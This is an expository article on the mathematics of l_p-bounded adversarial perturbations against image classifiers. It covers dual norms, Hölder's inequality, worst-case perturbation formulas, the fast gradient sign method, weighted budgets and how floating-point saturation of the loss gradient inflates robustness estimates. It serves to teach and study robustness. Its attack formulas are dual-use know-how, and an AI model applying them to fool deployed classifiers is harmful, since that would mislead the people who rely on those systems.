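# The dual norm of the gradient under l_p-bounded adversarial perturbations

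## Perturbation budgets, gradients and norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input of a machine learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such changes to security research by Battista Biggio and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could get past a trained classifier by solving a minimization problem over its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered input an adversarial example.

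Most of the literature measures the size of a perturbation with an l_p norm, one of a family of formulas for the length of a list of numbers. How much harm a small perturbation can do depends on the model's gradient, which lists how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. To compare gradients, one has to reduce each list to a single length too. The right formula for this is the dual norm, which is usually different from the norm that limits the perturbation. Researchers use the dual norm in attacks, training methods and proofs of robustness, sometimes without naming it.

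### Scores, margins and losses

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a vector x of d = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score, or logit, per class, f_1(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Class i gets e^(f_i) divided by the sum of e^(f_j) over all classes.

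The margin is the score of the predicted class c minus the score of a rival class j:

margin = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The predicted class has a positive margin over every other class. To change the prediction, an attacker has to push one of these margins below zero.

Training works with another quantity, the loss, which grades the model's output against the correct label y. For classifiers this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in terms of score differences:

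loss = log(1 + sum over k ≠ y of e^(f_k − f_y))

This form shows that the loss depends on the scores only through the margins of the correct class. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise it.

### What a budget allows

A perturbation budget is the set of input changes an attacker may use, usually all vectors delta whose l_p norm is at most epsilon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) rightly includes both the norm and epsilon in the definition of an adversarial example, because the claim that a model is robust can't be checked unless both are specified.

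For a vector v with entries v_1 to v_d and any p of at least 1, the l_p norm is

||v||_p = (|v_1|^p + ... + |v_d|^p)^(1/p)

The l_1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the l_2 norm is its Euclidean length. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value accounts for more of the norm, and in the limit the l_infinity norm equals that absolute value.

An l_1 budget caps the total change to an image, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few large changes. An l_infinity budget caps the change to each value but not how many values change. The l_2 budget falls between the two, and Hein and Andriushchenko describe its typical changes as spread out but still localized. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual sizes for CIFAR-10 as 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity. The last is a fraction of 255 because image files store each color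 value in steps of 1/255.

| Budget | Most that one value can change | Most that all 3,072 values can change by equally |
|---|---|---|
| l_1, size 12 | 1, the full range | 0.004, about 1 step |
| l_2, size 0.5 | 0.5, about 128 steps | 0.009, about 2.3 steps |
| l_infinity, size 8/255 | 0.031, 8 steps | 0.031, 8 steps |

None of the three budgets contains another. An attacker with the l_1 budget can switch twelve values from black to white, which the l_infinity budget rules out. The l_infinity budget allows a shift of the whole image by 8 steps, which has an l_2 norm of 1.74 and an l_1 norm of 96, far outside both other budgets. A model can therefore withstand every perturbation in one budget and still fail on some in another.

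The first row of the table also relies on the box constraint, which keeps every perturbed value between 0 and 1. An l_1 budget of 12 alone would let a single value change by 12, but the box limits that change to at most 1. Croce and Hein point out that the real budget is the intersection of the l_p ball and the box, and that this intersection differs most from the ball for l_1, where epsilon is large.

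These norms only roughly measure what a person would notice. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) say that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and they decline to pick a best one. They also use L_0, the number of altered pixels. L_0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same, so the duality rule does not cover it.

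### The gradient and the first-order approximation

The gradient of a function F at an input x is the vector g of its partial derivatives. Its entry g_i is the rate at which F changes as x_i changes and the other entries of x stay fixed. These derivatives are with respect to the pixels, whereas the gradients used in training are with respect to the weights. The same software computes both, and anyone who has the model's weights can run it.

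The first-order approximation replaces F near x by a linear function:

F(x + delta) ≈ F(x) + g_1·delta_1 + ... + g_d·delta_d

The sum on the right is the inner product of g and delta. The two sides are equal when F is linear. For a neural network, the approximation is good when delta is tiny and may be poor otherwise, and how tiny delta must be is an empirical question. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, concede that higher-order terms could dominate at realistic perturbation sizes, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice.

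For some networks, the gradient describes the loss only very close to the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses, including one that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. That network's loss has flat stretches separated by jumps, and moving the input by as little as a tenth of a percent can cross a jump, so the gradient describes only the current stretch. Ordinary gradient attacks failed, but an attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points cut the accuracy of the defense's stronger version from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

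A linear example avoids this complication. Take an input with four values and a model with two classes, A and B, and let the score of A minus the score of B be

m(x) = 3·x_1 − 4·x_2 + 0·x_3 + 12·x_4 + b

where the constant b is such that m = 2.6 at the input in question. The model predicts A there, with a margin of 2.6. The gradient of the margin is g = (3, −4, 0, 12) at every point. Raising x_1 by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the margin, raising x_2 by 0.1 takes away 0.4, x_3 has no effect, and x_4 matters most. To change the prediction, an attacker must find a delta inside the budget whose inner product with g is below −2.6. (Flipping every sign in delta turns the largest possible fall in the margin into the largest possible rise. Norms ignore signs, so the two are equal in size.)

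### Two gradients that are easy to confuse

Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss. Certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below some size changes the prediction, need the gradient of the margin. With two classes and a correct prediction, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the margin

where p is the model's probability for the correct class. The two gradients lie on the same line and point in opposite directions, as they should, since raising the loss means lowering the margin. They differ in length by the factor 1 − p. If A is the correct class in the example, a margin of 2.6 makes p about 0.93, so the gradient of the loss is about −0.069 times g, or (−0.21, 0.28, 0, −0.83).

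The factor 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class, makes the loss gradient shrink when the model is confident in that class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This difference is close to zero once the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class. For large margins m, 1 − p is close to e^(−m), so each extra unit of margin cuts the factor by almost two thirds.

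The loss gradient can shrink in this way without the model becoming more robust. Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten leaves the model's prediction for every input unchanged, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. The margin becomes 26 and its gradient 10g, so their ratio stays the same. But the length of the loss gradient falls from 0.069 times the length of g to about 5 × 10^−11 times. That is a decrease by a factor of over a billion with no change in robustness, so a small loss gradient is not a reliable sign of safety.

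In exact arithmetic, an attacker could get around this by using only the gradient's direction, as the fast gradient sign method does by keeping only the signs of its components. But rounding can change the computed direction. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic standard code sets the derivative for the correct class to zero once the margin passes about 16.6, while the derivatives for the other classes stay nonzero until about 88. Between those two values, the computed gradient in a two-class model is short and depends only on the rival class's score, so it may no longer lie along the margin's gradient.

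Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes a gradient-based step and returns to the allowed set, with an l_infinity budget of 0.031. Almost every entry of the loss gradient came out as zero, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that floating-point errors of this kind explain why cross-entropy attacks often overestimate robustness.

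With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the margin gradients for all the rival classes, each weighted by that rival's probability. This sum can point in a direction that is not the best way to reach any one rival. A certificate has to treat each rival separately, because a single negative margin is enough to change the prediction.

### Which length of the gradient?

The vector g = (3, −4, 0, 12) has an l_1 norm of 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19, an l_2 norm of √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13, and an l_infinity norm of 12. Which of these measures how fragile the input is depends on the norm used to bound the perturbation.

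When a budget limits the l_p norm of the perturbation, the largest first-order change per unit of budget is the gradient's l_q norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1 pairs with infinity. For the example gradient, this is 19 under an l_infinity budget, 13 under an l_2 budget and 12 under an l_1 budget.

Using the wrong norm of the gradient can cause a larger error in higher dimensions. For any nonzero vector with d entries, the l_1 norm is between 1 and the square root of d times the l_2 norm. With d = 4 the ratio is at most 2, and in the example it is 19/13, or about 1.5. With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, it can reach 55. The ratio is largest when all the entries are equal in size and falls to 1 when only one is nonzero. It can be close to the maximum even when the entries vary. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the ratio is about 0.8 times the square root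 of d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. The l_1 norm can be as much as d times the l_infinity norm.

If a gradient has 3,072 entries of 0.01, its l_infinity norm is 0.01, its l_2 norm is 0.55 and its l_1 norm is 30.7. Switching one value from black to white moves the score by 0.01. Moving every value by 8/255, with the directions chosen so that the effects add up, moves the score by 0.96. Zhao considers this kind of sum the clearest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents, because a model that relies on many weak features gives an attacker many small effects to combine.

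The size of a budget also depends on dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that if each pixel changes by a typical fixed amount, the l_p norm of the whole change grows like d^(1/p), and they propose scaling epsilon to match. On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity budget of 8/255 then corresponds to 1.74 for l_2 and 96 for l_1. The customary budgets of 0.5 and 12 are about a third and an eighth of these values, so a model's robust accuracy (the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack) can be higher under l_2 than under l_infinity merely because the l_2 attack is limited to a relatively smaller perturbation.

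## Why the gradient is measured in the dual norm

When an l_p norm bounds the perturbations, we measure the gradient in the l_q norm because a derivative acts on perturbations, so its size depends on how we measure them.

### The derivative as a linear function

At a fixed input x, the first-order approximation maps each perturbation delta to a predicted change in F. This map is linear, since scaling delta scales the predicted change by the same factor, and the predicted change for a sum of two perturbations is the sum of their predicted changes. A linear map from a vector space to the real numbers is called a linear functional, and the continuous linear functionals on a space form its dual space. The derivative of F at x is this map, so it belongs to the dual of the space of perturbations.

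Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, extend a method for training image generators from the l_2 norm to other norms, and for this they need a definition of the derivative that doesn't mention coordinates. It is the continuous linear functional D for which

|F(x + delta) − F(x) − D(delta)| / ||delta|| → 0 as delta shrinks to zero.

The gradient g is defined only once we choose coordinates. It lists the coefficients of D in those coordinates, so D(delta) is the inner product g · delta.

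A change of units shows that the gradient g and the perturbation delta are different kinds of object. If a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every entry of delta becomes 255 times larger, and every entry of g becomes 255 times smaller because one unit is now a much smaller change in brightness. The product g · delta stays the same because the model's behavior hasn't changed. Perturbations are measured in units of brightness and gradients in score per unit of brightness, so there is no reason to expect one formula for length to suit both.

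Once there is a norm for perturbations, however, it fixes a norm for functionals. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g · delta takes on the unit ball:

||g||_dual = sup of g · delta over all delta with ||delta|| ≤ 1

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds. Zvavitch (2020), in *Functions of Real Variables*, lists two equivalent forms. The first is the supremum of |g · delta| over perturbations of length exactly 1, and the second is the supremum of |g · delta| / ||delta|| over all nonzero perturbations. They agree because rescaling delta does not change the ratio, and because the ball contains −delta whenever it contains delta. Rescaling also shows that the supremum of g · delta over perturbations of length at most epsilon is epsilon times the dual norm.

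Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress that the "largest" change in this definition is the one an adversary would cause. Random noise usually has a smaller effect because its contributions to the output partly cancel. For the gradient g = (3, −4, 0, 12), suppose each coordinate of the input is changed by epsilon, up or down at random. The first-order change in the output is equally likely to be 19, 13, 11 or 5 times epsilon, in either direction, and its root mean square is 13 times epsilon. An adversary would choose the signs that give 19 times epsilon. In the earlier case of 3,072 gradient entries of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, random signs typically move the score by about 0.017, compared with 0.96 for signs chosen by an adversary.

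### The dual of l_p is l_q

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the proof has three steps. The conjugate exponent q comes from 1/p + 1/q = 1.

**Young's inequality.** For any a and b of at least zero,

a·b ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q

with equality exactly when a^p = b^q. If a or b is zero, this is immediate. Otherwise write a = e^(s/p) and b = e^(t/q). The left side becomes e^(s/p + t/q), which is the exponential function evaluated at a weighted average of s and t. The weights are 1/p and 1/q, and they add up to one because the exponents are conjugate. The right side becomes e^s/p + e^t/q, the same weighted average of e^s and e^t. The exponential curve bends upward, so its value at an average lies below the average of its values, unless s = t. And s = t means a^p = b^q.

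**Hölder's inequality.** For all vectors g and delta with d entries,

|g · delta| ≤ ||g||_q · ||delta||_p

If either vector is zero, both sides are zero. Otherwise divide each vector by its own norm: set a_i = |delta_i| / ||delta||_p and b_i = |g_i| / ||g||_q. Apply Young's inequality to each pair and add up. The numbers a_i^p sum to 1, and so do the numbers b_i^q, so the total of the products a_i·b_i is at most 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying back by the two norms gives the result. Equality holds when |delta_i|^p is the same multiple of |g_i|^q for every i and the products g_i·delta_i all have the same sign or vanish. (Leonard James Rogers published a form of the inequality in 1888, a year before Otto Hölder.)

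**A perturbation that reaches the bound.** Hölder's inequality shows that the dual norm is at most ||g||_q. To show that it is no smaller, one needs a single delta of length 1 with g · delta = ||g||_q. The equality condition leaves only one candidate when g is not zero:

delta_i = sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ||g||_q^(q−1)

The vector with entries sign(g_i)|g_i|^(q−1) / ||g||_q^(q−1) has unit l_p norm. Since (q − 1)·p = q, the absolute values of its entries, raised to the p-th power, are |g_i|^q / ||g||_q^q, and these sum to 1. Its inner product with g is the sum of |g_i|^q divided by ||g||_q^(q−1), which equals ||g||_q.

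When p = 3, q = 3/2, and the l_(3/2) norm of the example gradient is (3^1.5 + 4^1.5 + 12^1.5)^(2/3), or about 14.42. The formula gives delta ≈ (0.456, −0.527, 0, 0.912), whose l_3 norm is 1, and g · delta ≈ 1.37 + 2.11 + 10.95, which is 14.42 up to rounding. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the same vector from the same equality condition. The version in its main text is the one to copy, because the lemma in the appendix mistakenly has the l_p norm of g in the denominator instead of the l_q norm. With p = 3, this misprint would make the example perturbation about 9% too long for its budget.

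The result is exact when the function under attack is linear. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) treats such a case, in which an adversary adds v to a vector L with d entries to lower a similarity score, (L · L + L · v)/d. If v has l_p norm at most epsilon, the largest possible drop is epsilon·||L||_q/d. The paper adds that ||L||_q grows more slowly than d, which would make the drop negligible for long vectors. If the entries of L keep a typical size as d grows, that is true for every finite p, because ||L||_q grows like d^(1/q). It is false for an l_infinity budget, where q = 1 and the norm grows in proportion to d.

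### The cases p = 1 and p = infinity

Young's inequality has no meaning when one exponent is infinite, but these cases are easier. Under an l_infinity budget of size 1, no entry of delta exceeds 1 in absolute value, so

g · delta ≤ |g_1| + ... + |g_d| = ||g||_1

and the perturbation whose entries are the signs of g reaches this value. Under an l_1 budget of size 1, replace every |g_i| by the largest of them:

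g · delta ≤ (max of |g_i|) · (|delta_1| + ... + |delta_d|) ≤ ||g||_infinity

Under the l_1 budget, a perturbation that puts the whole budget on one coordinate where |g_i| is largest maximizes the inner product with the gradient g. For the example gradient, the maximum is 12 under the l_1 budget, reached by (0, 0, 0, 1), and 19 under the l_infinity budget, reached by (1, −1, 0, 1).

Unlike for 1 < p < infinity, the best perturbation need not be unique when p = 1 or p = infinity. The third entry of the l_infinity solution (1, −1, 0, 1) could be anything from −1 to 1, because g_3 is zero. Under an l_1 budget, if two gradient entries tied for largest in absolute value, the attacker could split the budget between them in any proportion. For p = infinity, equality in Hölder's inequality requires |delta_i| to equal its maximum wherever g_i is nonzero. For p = 1, it requires delta_i to be zero wherever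 |g_i| is below its maximum.

### Why no other norm will do

A useful measure N(g) of the gradient's size should give a bound on g · delta that is both valid and tight, and only the dual norm does. The bound is valid if g · delta never exceeds N(g)·||delta||, so N(g) must be at least the supremum of (g · delta)/||delta|| over nonzero delta, which is the dual norm by definition. The bound is tight if, for every g, some nonzero delta makes the two sides equal, so N(g) can be no larger than that supremum.

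With the example gradient, each wrong pairing fails on one condition or the other:

| Budget | l_1 norm of g (19) | l_2 norm of g (13) | l_infinity norm of g (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | exact | too low | too low |
| l_2 | too high | exact | too low |
| l_1 | too high | too high | exact |

Underestimating how far an attacker can lower the margin is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the linear example, the margin is 2.6. An attacker with an l_infinity budget of 0.15 can lower it by 19 × 0.15 = 2.85 and change the prediction, but someone who used the l_2 norm would compute 13 × 0.15 = 1.95 and declare the input safe. An overestimate can make a safe input look vulnerable. An attacker with an l_1 budget of 0.21 can lower the margin by only 2.52, but the l_2 norm gives 2.73, which exceeds the margin.

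Multiplying the wrong norm by a suitable constant gives a valid upper bound, but a less tight one. For an l_infinity budget, the square root of d times the l_2 norm is always an upper bound. In the example, this bound is 26, while the true value is 19. On CIFAR-10, it can be 55 times too high.

Even with the right norm, the box constraint also makes the bound somewhat looser. The constraint only removes perturbations from the ball, so the dual norm is still an upper bound, but an attacker can't reach it if, say, the best perturbation would brighten a pixel that is already white.

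### The geometry of polar balls

The duality also has a geometric description. The polar of a set B of perturbations is the set of all gradients g with g · delta ≤ 1 for every delta in B. When B is the unit ball of a norm, this condition holds exactly when the dual norm of g is at most 1, so the polar of B is the unit ball of the dual norm. *James' weak compactness theorem* (Moors and White, 2017) lists this among several properties of polars.

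The l_infinity unit ball is a cube whose corners are the vectors with every entry equal to 1 or -1. Its polar is the l_1 unit ball, or cross-polytope. In two dimensions the pair is a square and a diamond, and in three a cube and an octahedron. The corners of each shape correspond to the faces of the other. Each corner s of the cube imposes the condition s · g ≤ 1, which defines one face of the cross-polytope. In the four dimensions of the example, the cube has 16 corners and 8 faces, and the cross-polytope has 8 corners and 16 faces. The l_2 ball is its own polar.

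A linear function on a shape with flat faces reaches its maximum at at least one corner. On CIFAR-10, an l_1 budget gives 6,144 corners, one positive and one negative for each of the 3,072 input values. An l_infinity budget gives 2^3,072 corners, which is far too many to search, but the attacker can choose the best sign for each value separately. Together, these choices give a maximum equal to the l_1 norm of the gradient times the budget.

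Moors and White also list how changing a set changes its polar. Enlarging the set shrinks the polar, since more perturbations impose more conditions. The l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the cube, so their polars are nested in the reverse order. Every gradient's l_1 norm is therefore at least as large as its l_2 norm, which is at least as large as its l_infinity norm.

### From the gradient's norm back to the perturbation's

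Taking the dual twice gives back the original norm. For every perturbation delta,

||delta|| = max of g · delta over all g with ||g||_dual ≤ 1

The right side can't exceed the left, by the definition of the dual norm. Equality requires a functional of dual norm 1 whose value at delta is ||delta||. For l_p norms, the explicit formula above gives one, with p and q exchanged. For an arbitrary norm, the Hahn-Banach theorem gives one, and Moors and White prove that theorem by extending a functional one dimension at a time.

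Begin on the line through delta, and let f(c·delta) = c·||delta||. On this line f never exceeds the norm. Now add a new direction z. To extend f, one has to choose its value at z, call it alpha, so that f still never exceeds the norm. That requires

f(m) − ||m − z|| ≤ alpha ≤ ||n + z|| − f(n)

for all m and n where f already has a value. Such an alpha exists if no left side exceeds any right side, which is to say, if f(m) + f(n) ≤ ||m − z|| + ||n + z||. And this holds because f(m) + f(n) = f(m + n) ≤ ||m + n||, and the triangle inequality does the rest. In d dimensions, d − 1 such extensions finish the job. In infinitely many dimensions the same step works, but Moors and White need Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to carry it through the whole space.

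Two different norms never share a dual, so choosing a norm for the gradient also fixes the one perturbation norm for which it gives a valid and tight bound on first-order changes. For example, keeping the l_1 norm of the gradient small controls first-order changes under an l_infinity budget, even if that was not the intention.

### What finite dimension buys

So far "sup" and "max" have been interchangeable. This is safe in any norm when the input has finitely many entries, because the closed unit ball is then compact and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum (Ramesh, 2020, *Weak Topologies*). An infinite-dimensional unit ball is never compact in its own norm, so a worst perturbation may not exist.

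Consider infinite sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum, with the l_1 norm. Let g = (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...). The supremum of g · delta over the unit ball is 1, because an attacker can bring g · delta as close to 1 as desired by putting the whole budget on a coordinate far enough out. But no perturbation in the ball attains the supremum, because every entry of g is below 1.

Whether this can happen depends on whether the space is reflexive. Every perturbation delta defines a functional on the dual space that sends g to g · delta, so delta has a copy in the dual of the dual, called the double dual. A space is reflexive if these copies make up the entire double dual. By James's theorem, a complete normed space (a Banach space) is reflexive if and only if every continuous linear functional on it attains its norm at some point of the unit ball. Moors and White trace the result to a 1933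 conjecture by Stanisław Mazur. Robert James proved it in 1957 for spaces with a countable dense subset and in 1963 for all Banach spaces, and later showed that it fails without completeness.

The sequence spaces l_p with p strictly between 1 and infinity are reflexive, so a worst perturbation exists in each of them. The spaces l_1 and l_infinity are not reflexive. The dual of l_1 is l_infinity, as in finite dimension, but the dual of l_infinity is larger than l_1. For example, the function that assigns each convergent sequence its limit is linear, and the absolute value of the limit never exceeds the supremum of the absolute values of the entries. Hahn-Banach therefore extends this function to all bounded sequences without increasing its norm of 1. If the extension had the form g_1·delta_1 + g_2·delta_2 + ... for some list g, every g_i would be zero, because the extension is zero on every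 sequence with a single nonzero entry. But its value on the constant sequence (1, 1, 1, ...) is 1, so it cannot have this form.

Suppose a model's score for an infinite signal is the signal's limit. Every partial derivative is then zero, and so is their l_1 norm. But an attack that raises the whole signal by epsilon still raises the score by epsilon. The dual norm of the derivative is 1, which can't be computed from the partial derivatives.

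Functions on an interval or a square behave in much the same way. The lecture notes *The Riesz Representation for the Dual of Lp* state that, for 1 ≤ p < ∞, the dual of L^p, the space of functions whose p-th power has a finite integral, is L^q. Adler and Lunz omit the restriction on p, but this does not affect their method, which assumes a countable dense subset, something L^infinity lacks. *Localizing Weak Convergence in L_∞* (2018) presents a theorem of Kôsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt that every continuous functional on L^infinity is an integral against a finitely additive measure, which assigns sizes to sets that add up correctly over finitely many pieces but perhaps not over infinitely many. *Topological duals of Banach function spaces* (2020) uses a further result that splits each such measure uniquely into a countably additive part and a "purely finitely additive" remainder. The countably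 additive part corresponds to an ordinary gradient function in L^1, and the remainder is the analogue of the limit functional. Concrete examples of the remainder are scarce, and *Pure Measures, Density Measures and the Dual of L-infinity* (2017) suggests that this is probably why few people outside economic theory use such measures.

A best perturbation always exists for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because its input is a finite list. One may not exist when an image or a sound is treated as a function of continuous position or time, perhaps to get results that hold at every resolution. For example, let the first-order change in a score be the integral of t·delta(t) for t from 0 to 1, and let the integral of |delta| be at most 1. A spike of height n over the last 1/n of the interval changes the score by 1 − 1/(2n), so the supremum is 1, but no function attains it. On any finite grid, the best perturbation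 is a spike on the last grid point. This spike gets taller and narrower as the grid is refined, so the attacks do not converge to a function. If the L^2 norm is bounded instead, the best perturbation is proportional to t, and finer grids approximate it more closely.

### Budgets with weights

A plain l_p budget treats all input features alike, which makes little sense when they measure different things. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) gives the example of a credit application, whose features might include age, income and number of dependents. These features have different scales, and some are correlated. The paper instead uses the budget ||A·delta||_p ≤ epsilon, where A is a matrix.

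If A is invertible, the dual norm follows by substitution. Put u = A·delta, so that delta = A^(−1)·u. Then

g · delta = g · (A^(−1)·u) = (A^(−T)·g) · u

where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse. The only constraint on u is ||u||_p ≤ epsilon, so the largest first-order change is

epsilon · ||A^(−T)·g||_q

With a diagonal A, this divides each gradient entry by its weight. Suppose changes to x_4 in the example count four times as much as changes to the other inputs. The rescaled gradient is then (3, −4, 0, 3), with an l_1 norm of 10, an l_2 norm of about 5.8 and an l_infinity norm of 4. Under an l_1 budget, the attacker's best target changes from x_4 to x_2.

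The transpose matters once A mixes coordinates. Suppose p is infinity and A replaces delta_1 by delta_1 + delta_2, leaving the other entries alone. Then A^(−T)·g = (3, −7, 0, 12), and its dual norm is 22. Omitting the transpose gives A^(−1)·g = (7, −4, 0, 12) and the wrong value, 23. Substituting delta_1 = u_1 − delta_2 turns 3·delta_1 − 4·delta_2 + 12·delta_4 into 3·u_1 − 7·delta_2 + 12·delta_4. Each variable in the new expression can range independently between −1 and 1, so the maximum is 22.

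Erdemir and colleagues also derive weights from the data. Let Sigma be the covariance matrix of the features, and choose A so that A^T·A is the inverse of Sigma. (They write the transposed factor instead, which gives the same budget if A is the symmetric square root.) For p = 2 the length of A·delta is the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger for changes that go against the usual pattern of the data. The dual norm is then the square root of g^T·Sigma·g. This is also the standard deviation of the linear score g · x over the data, so with one unit of budget the attacker can move the score by one standard deviation. If the features in the example all have variance 1, and the only correlation is 0.9 between x_1 and x_2, the dual norm falls from 13 to about 12.1. The contribution of x_1 and x_2 alone falls from 5 to 1.8, because the attacker has to raise one while lowering the other to exploit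 both, and in the data they rise and fall together.

To test such budgets, Erdemir and colleagues trained malware detectors on perturbed examples and then attacked them with modified Windows program files. When the training perturbations were matched in average l_2 size, detectors trained with weighted budgets stopped more of the attacks than those trained with a uniform budget in every comparison. This is evidence that the weights describe real attackers better in this setting. The duality holds for any invertible A, whether or not its weights describe real attackers.

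The same calculation works for some budgets that treat images as functions. Adler and Lunz use Sobolev norms, which split an image into spatial frequencies and, in the version that emphasizes edges, give the high frequencies more weight before measuring the length. The dual norm divides by those weights, so when the budget restricts fine-grained changes more tightly, the gradient norm gives less weight to fine-grained sensitivity.

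A norm can also be built from other norms. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which concerns neural networks that hedge financial risks, divides the input into blocks, multiplies the l_infinity norm of each block by a weight, and takes the l_p norm of the results. Applying Hölder's inequality within the blocks and then across them gives the dual norm, which divides the l_1 norm of each block by its weight and takes the l_q norm of the results. If the example gradient is split into (3, −4) and (0, 12), with weights 1 and 2 and p = 2, the blocks have l_1 norms of 7 and 12. Dividing by the weights gives 7 and 6, so the dual norm is the square root of 85, about 9.2.

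Some features can't change at all. For example, an attacker can't remove the permissions that Android malware needs to work. Such a feature has infinite weight, so we delete its entry from the gradient when computing the dual norm. Erdemir and colleagues do this with a mask that has ones for the features that can change and zeros for the rest. The mask has to multiply the perturbation or the gradient. Using it as the matrix A in the budget would have the opposite effect, because a feature with weight zero could change without limit and use none of the budget. A would then not be invertible, and the largest first-order change would be infinite unless the gradient were zero on every such feature.

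## The most damaging small perturbation under each budget

Scaling the vector that reaches Hölder's bound to the size of the budget gives the steepest-ascent direction, the most damaging perturbation to first order. For an l_p budget of size epsilon and a nonzero gradient g, it is

delta_i = epsilon · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ||g||_q^(q−1)

It raises the first-order approximation by epsilon·||g||_q.

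The exponent q − 1 determines how the attacker divides the budget among the inputs. For p = 2 it equals 1, so the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length epsilon, epsilon·g/||g||_2. As p grows, the exponent falls toward 0 and the entries of delta become more equal in size, until at p = infinity every input with a nonzero gradient entry moves by the full epsilon. As p falls toward 1, the exponent grows without bound, and in the limit the whole budget goes to the input whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value.

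Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, liken the formula at large p to a high-pass filter because it treats all gradient entries almost alike except those very close to zero. If an input coordinate's gradient entry is 12,000 times smaller than the largest one, that coordinate moves 74% as far as the coordinate with the largest entry at p = 32, but only 1/12,000 as far at p = 2.

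With g = (3, −4, 0, 12) and epsilon = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Budget | Best perturbation | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | 1.9 |
| l_3 (q = 1.5) | (0.046, −0.053, 0, 0.091) | 1.44 |
| l_2 | (0.023, −0.031, 0, 0.092) | 1.3 |
| l_1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 1.2 |

None of these perturbations would overturn the example's margin of 2.6 if its signs were flipped. The rises get smaller down the table because, at equal epsilon, each ball contains the next. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason many studies use the l_infinity norm. The reason is weak because epsilon need not be the same for every norm. An l_2 budget of 0.15 allows a rise of 1.95, which is more than an l_infinity budget of 0.1 allows.

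These figures are exact for a linear model. If the loss never rises when the correct class's score rises, the perturbation that lowers that score most also maximizes the loss, even if the loss is curved. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) use this fact in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*.

### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with a slow constrained optimizer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation. They started from a linear model, where the signs of the weights give the worst l_infinity perturbation and many changes, each too small for an 8-bit image to record, can add up to a large effect.

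They then guessed that neural networks are linear enough for the same perturbation to work, and applied the sign rule to the gradient of the loss:

adversarial input = x + epsilon · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is the fast gradient sign method, the p = infinity case of the formula above. A year later, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived the general formula in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* and recovered the sign rule as a limit.

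Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the method is exact. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Under the same budget, a neural network trained on all ten digits of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. On a photograph from ImageNet, shifting each pixel by about one color step changed GoogLeNet's classification.

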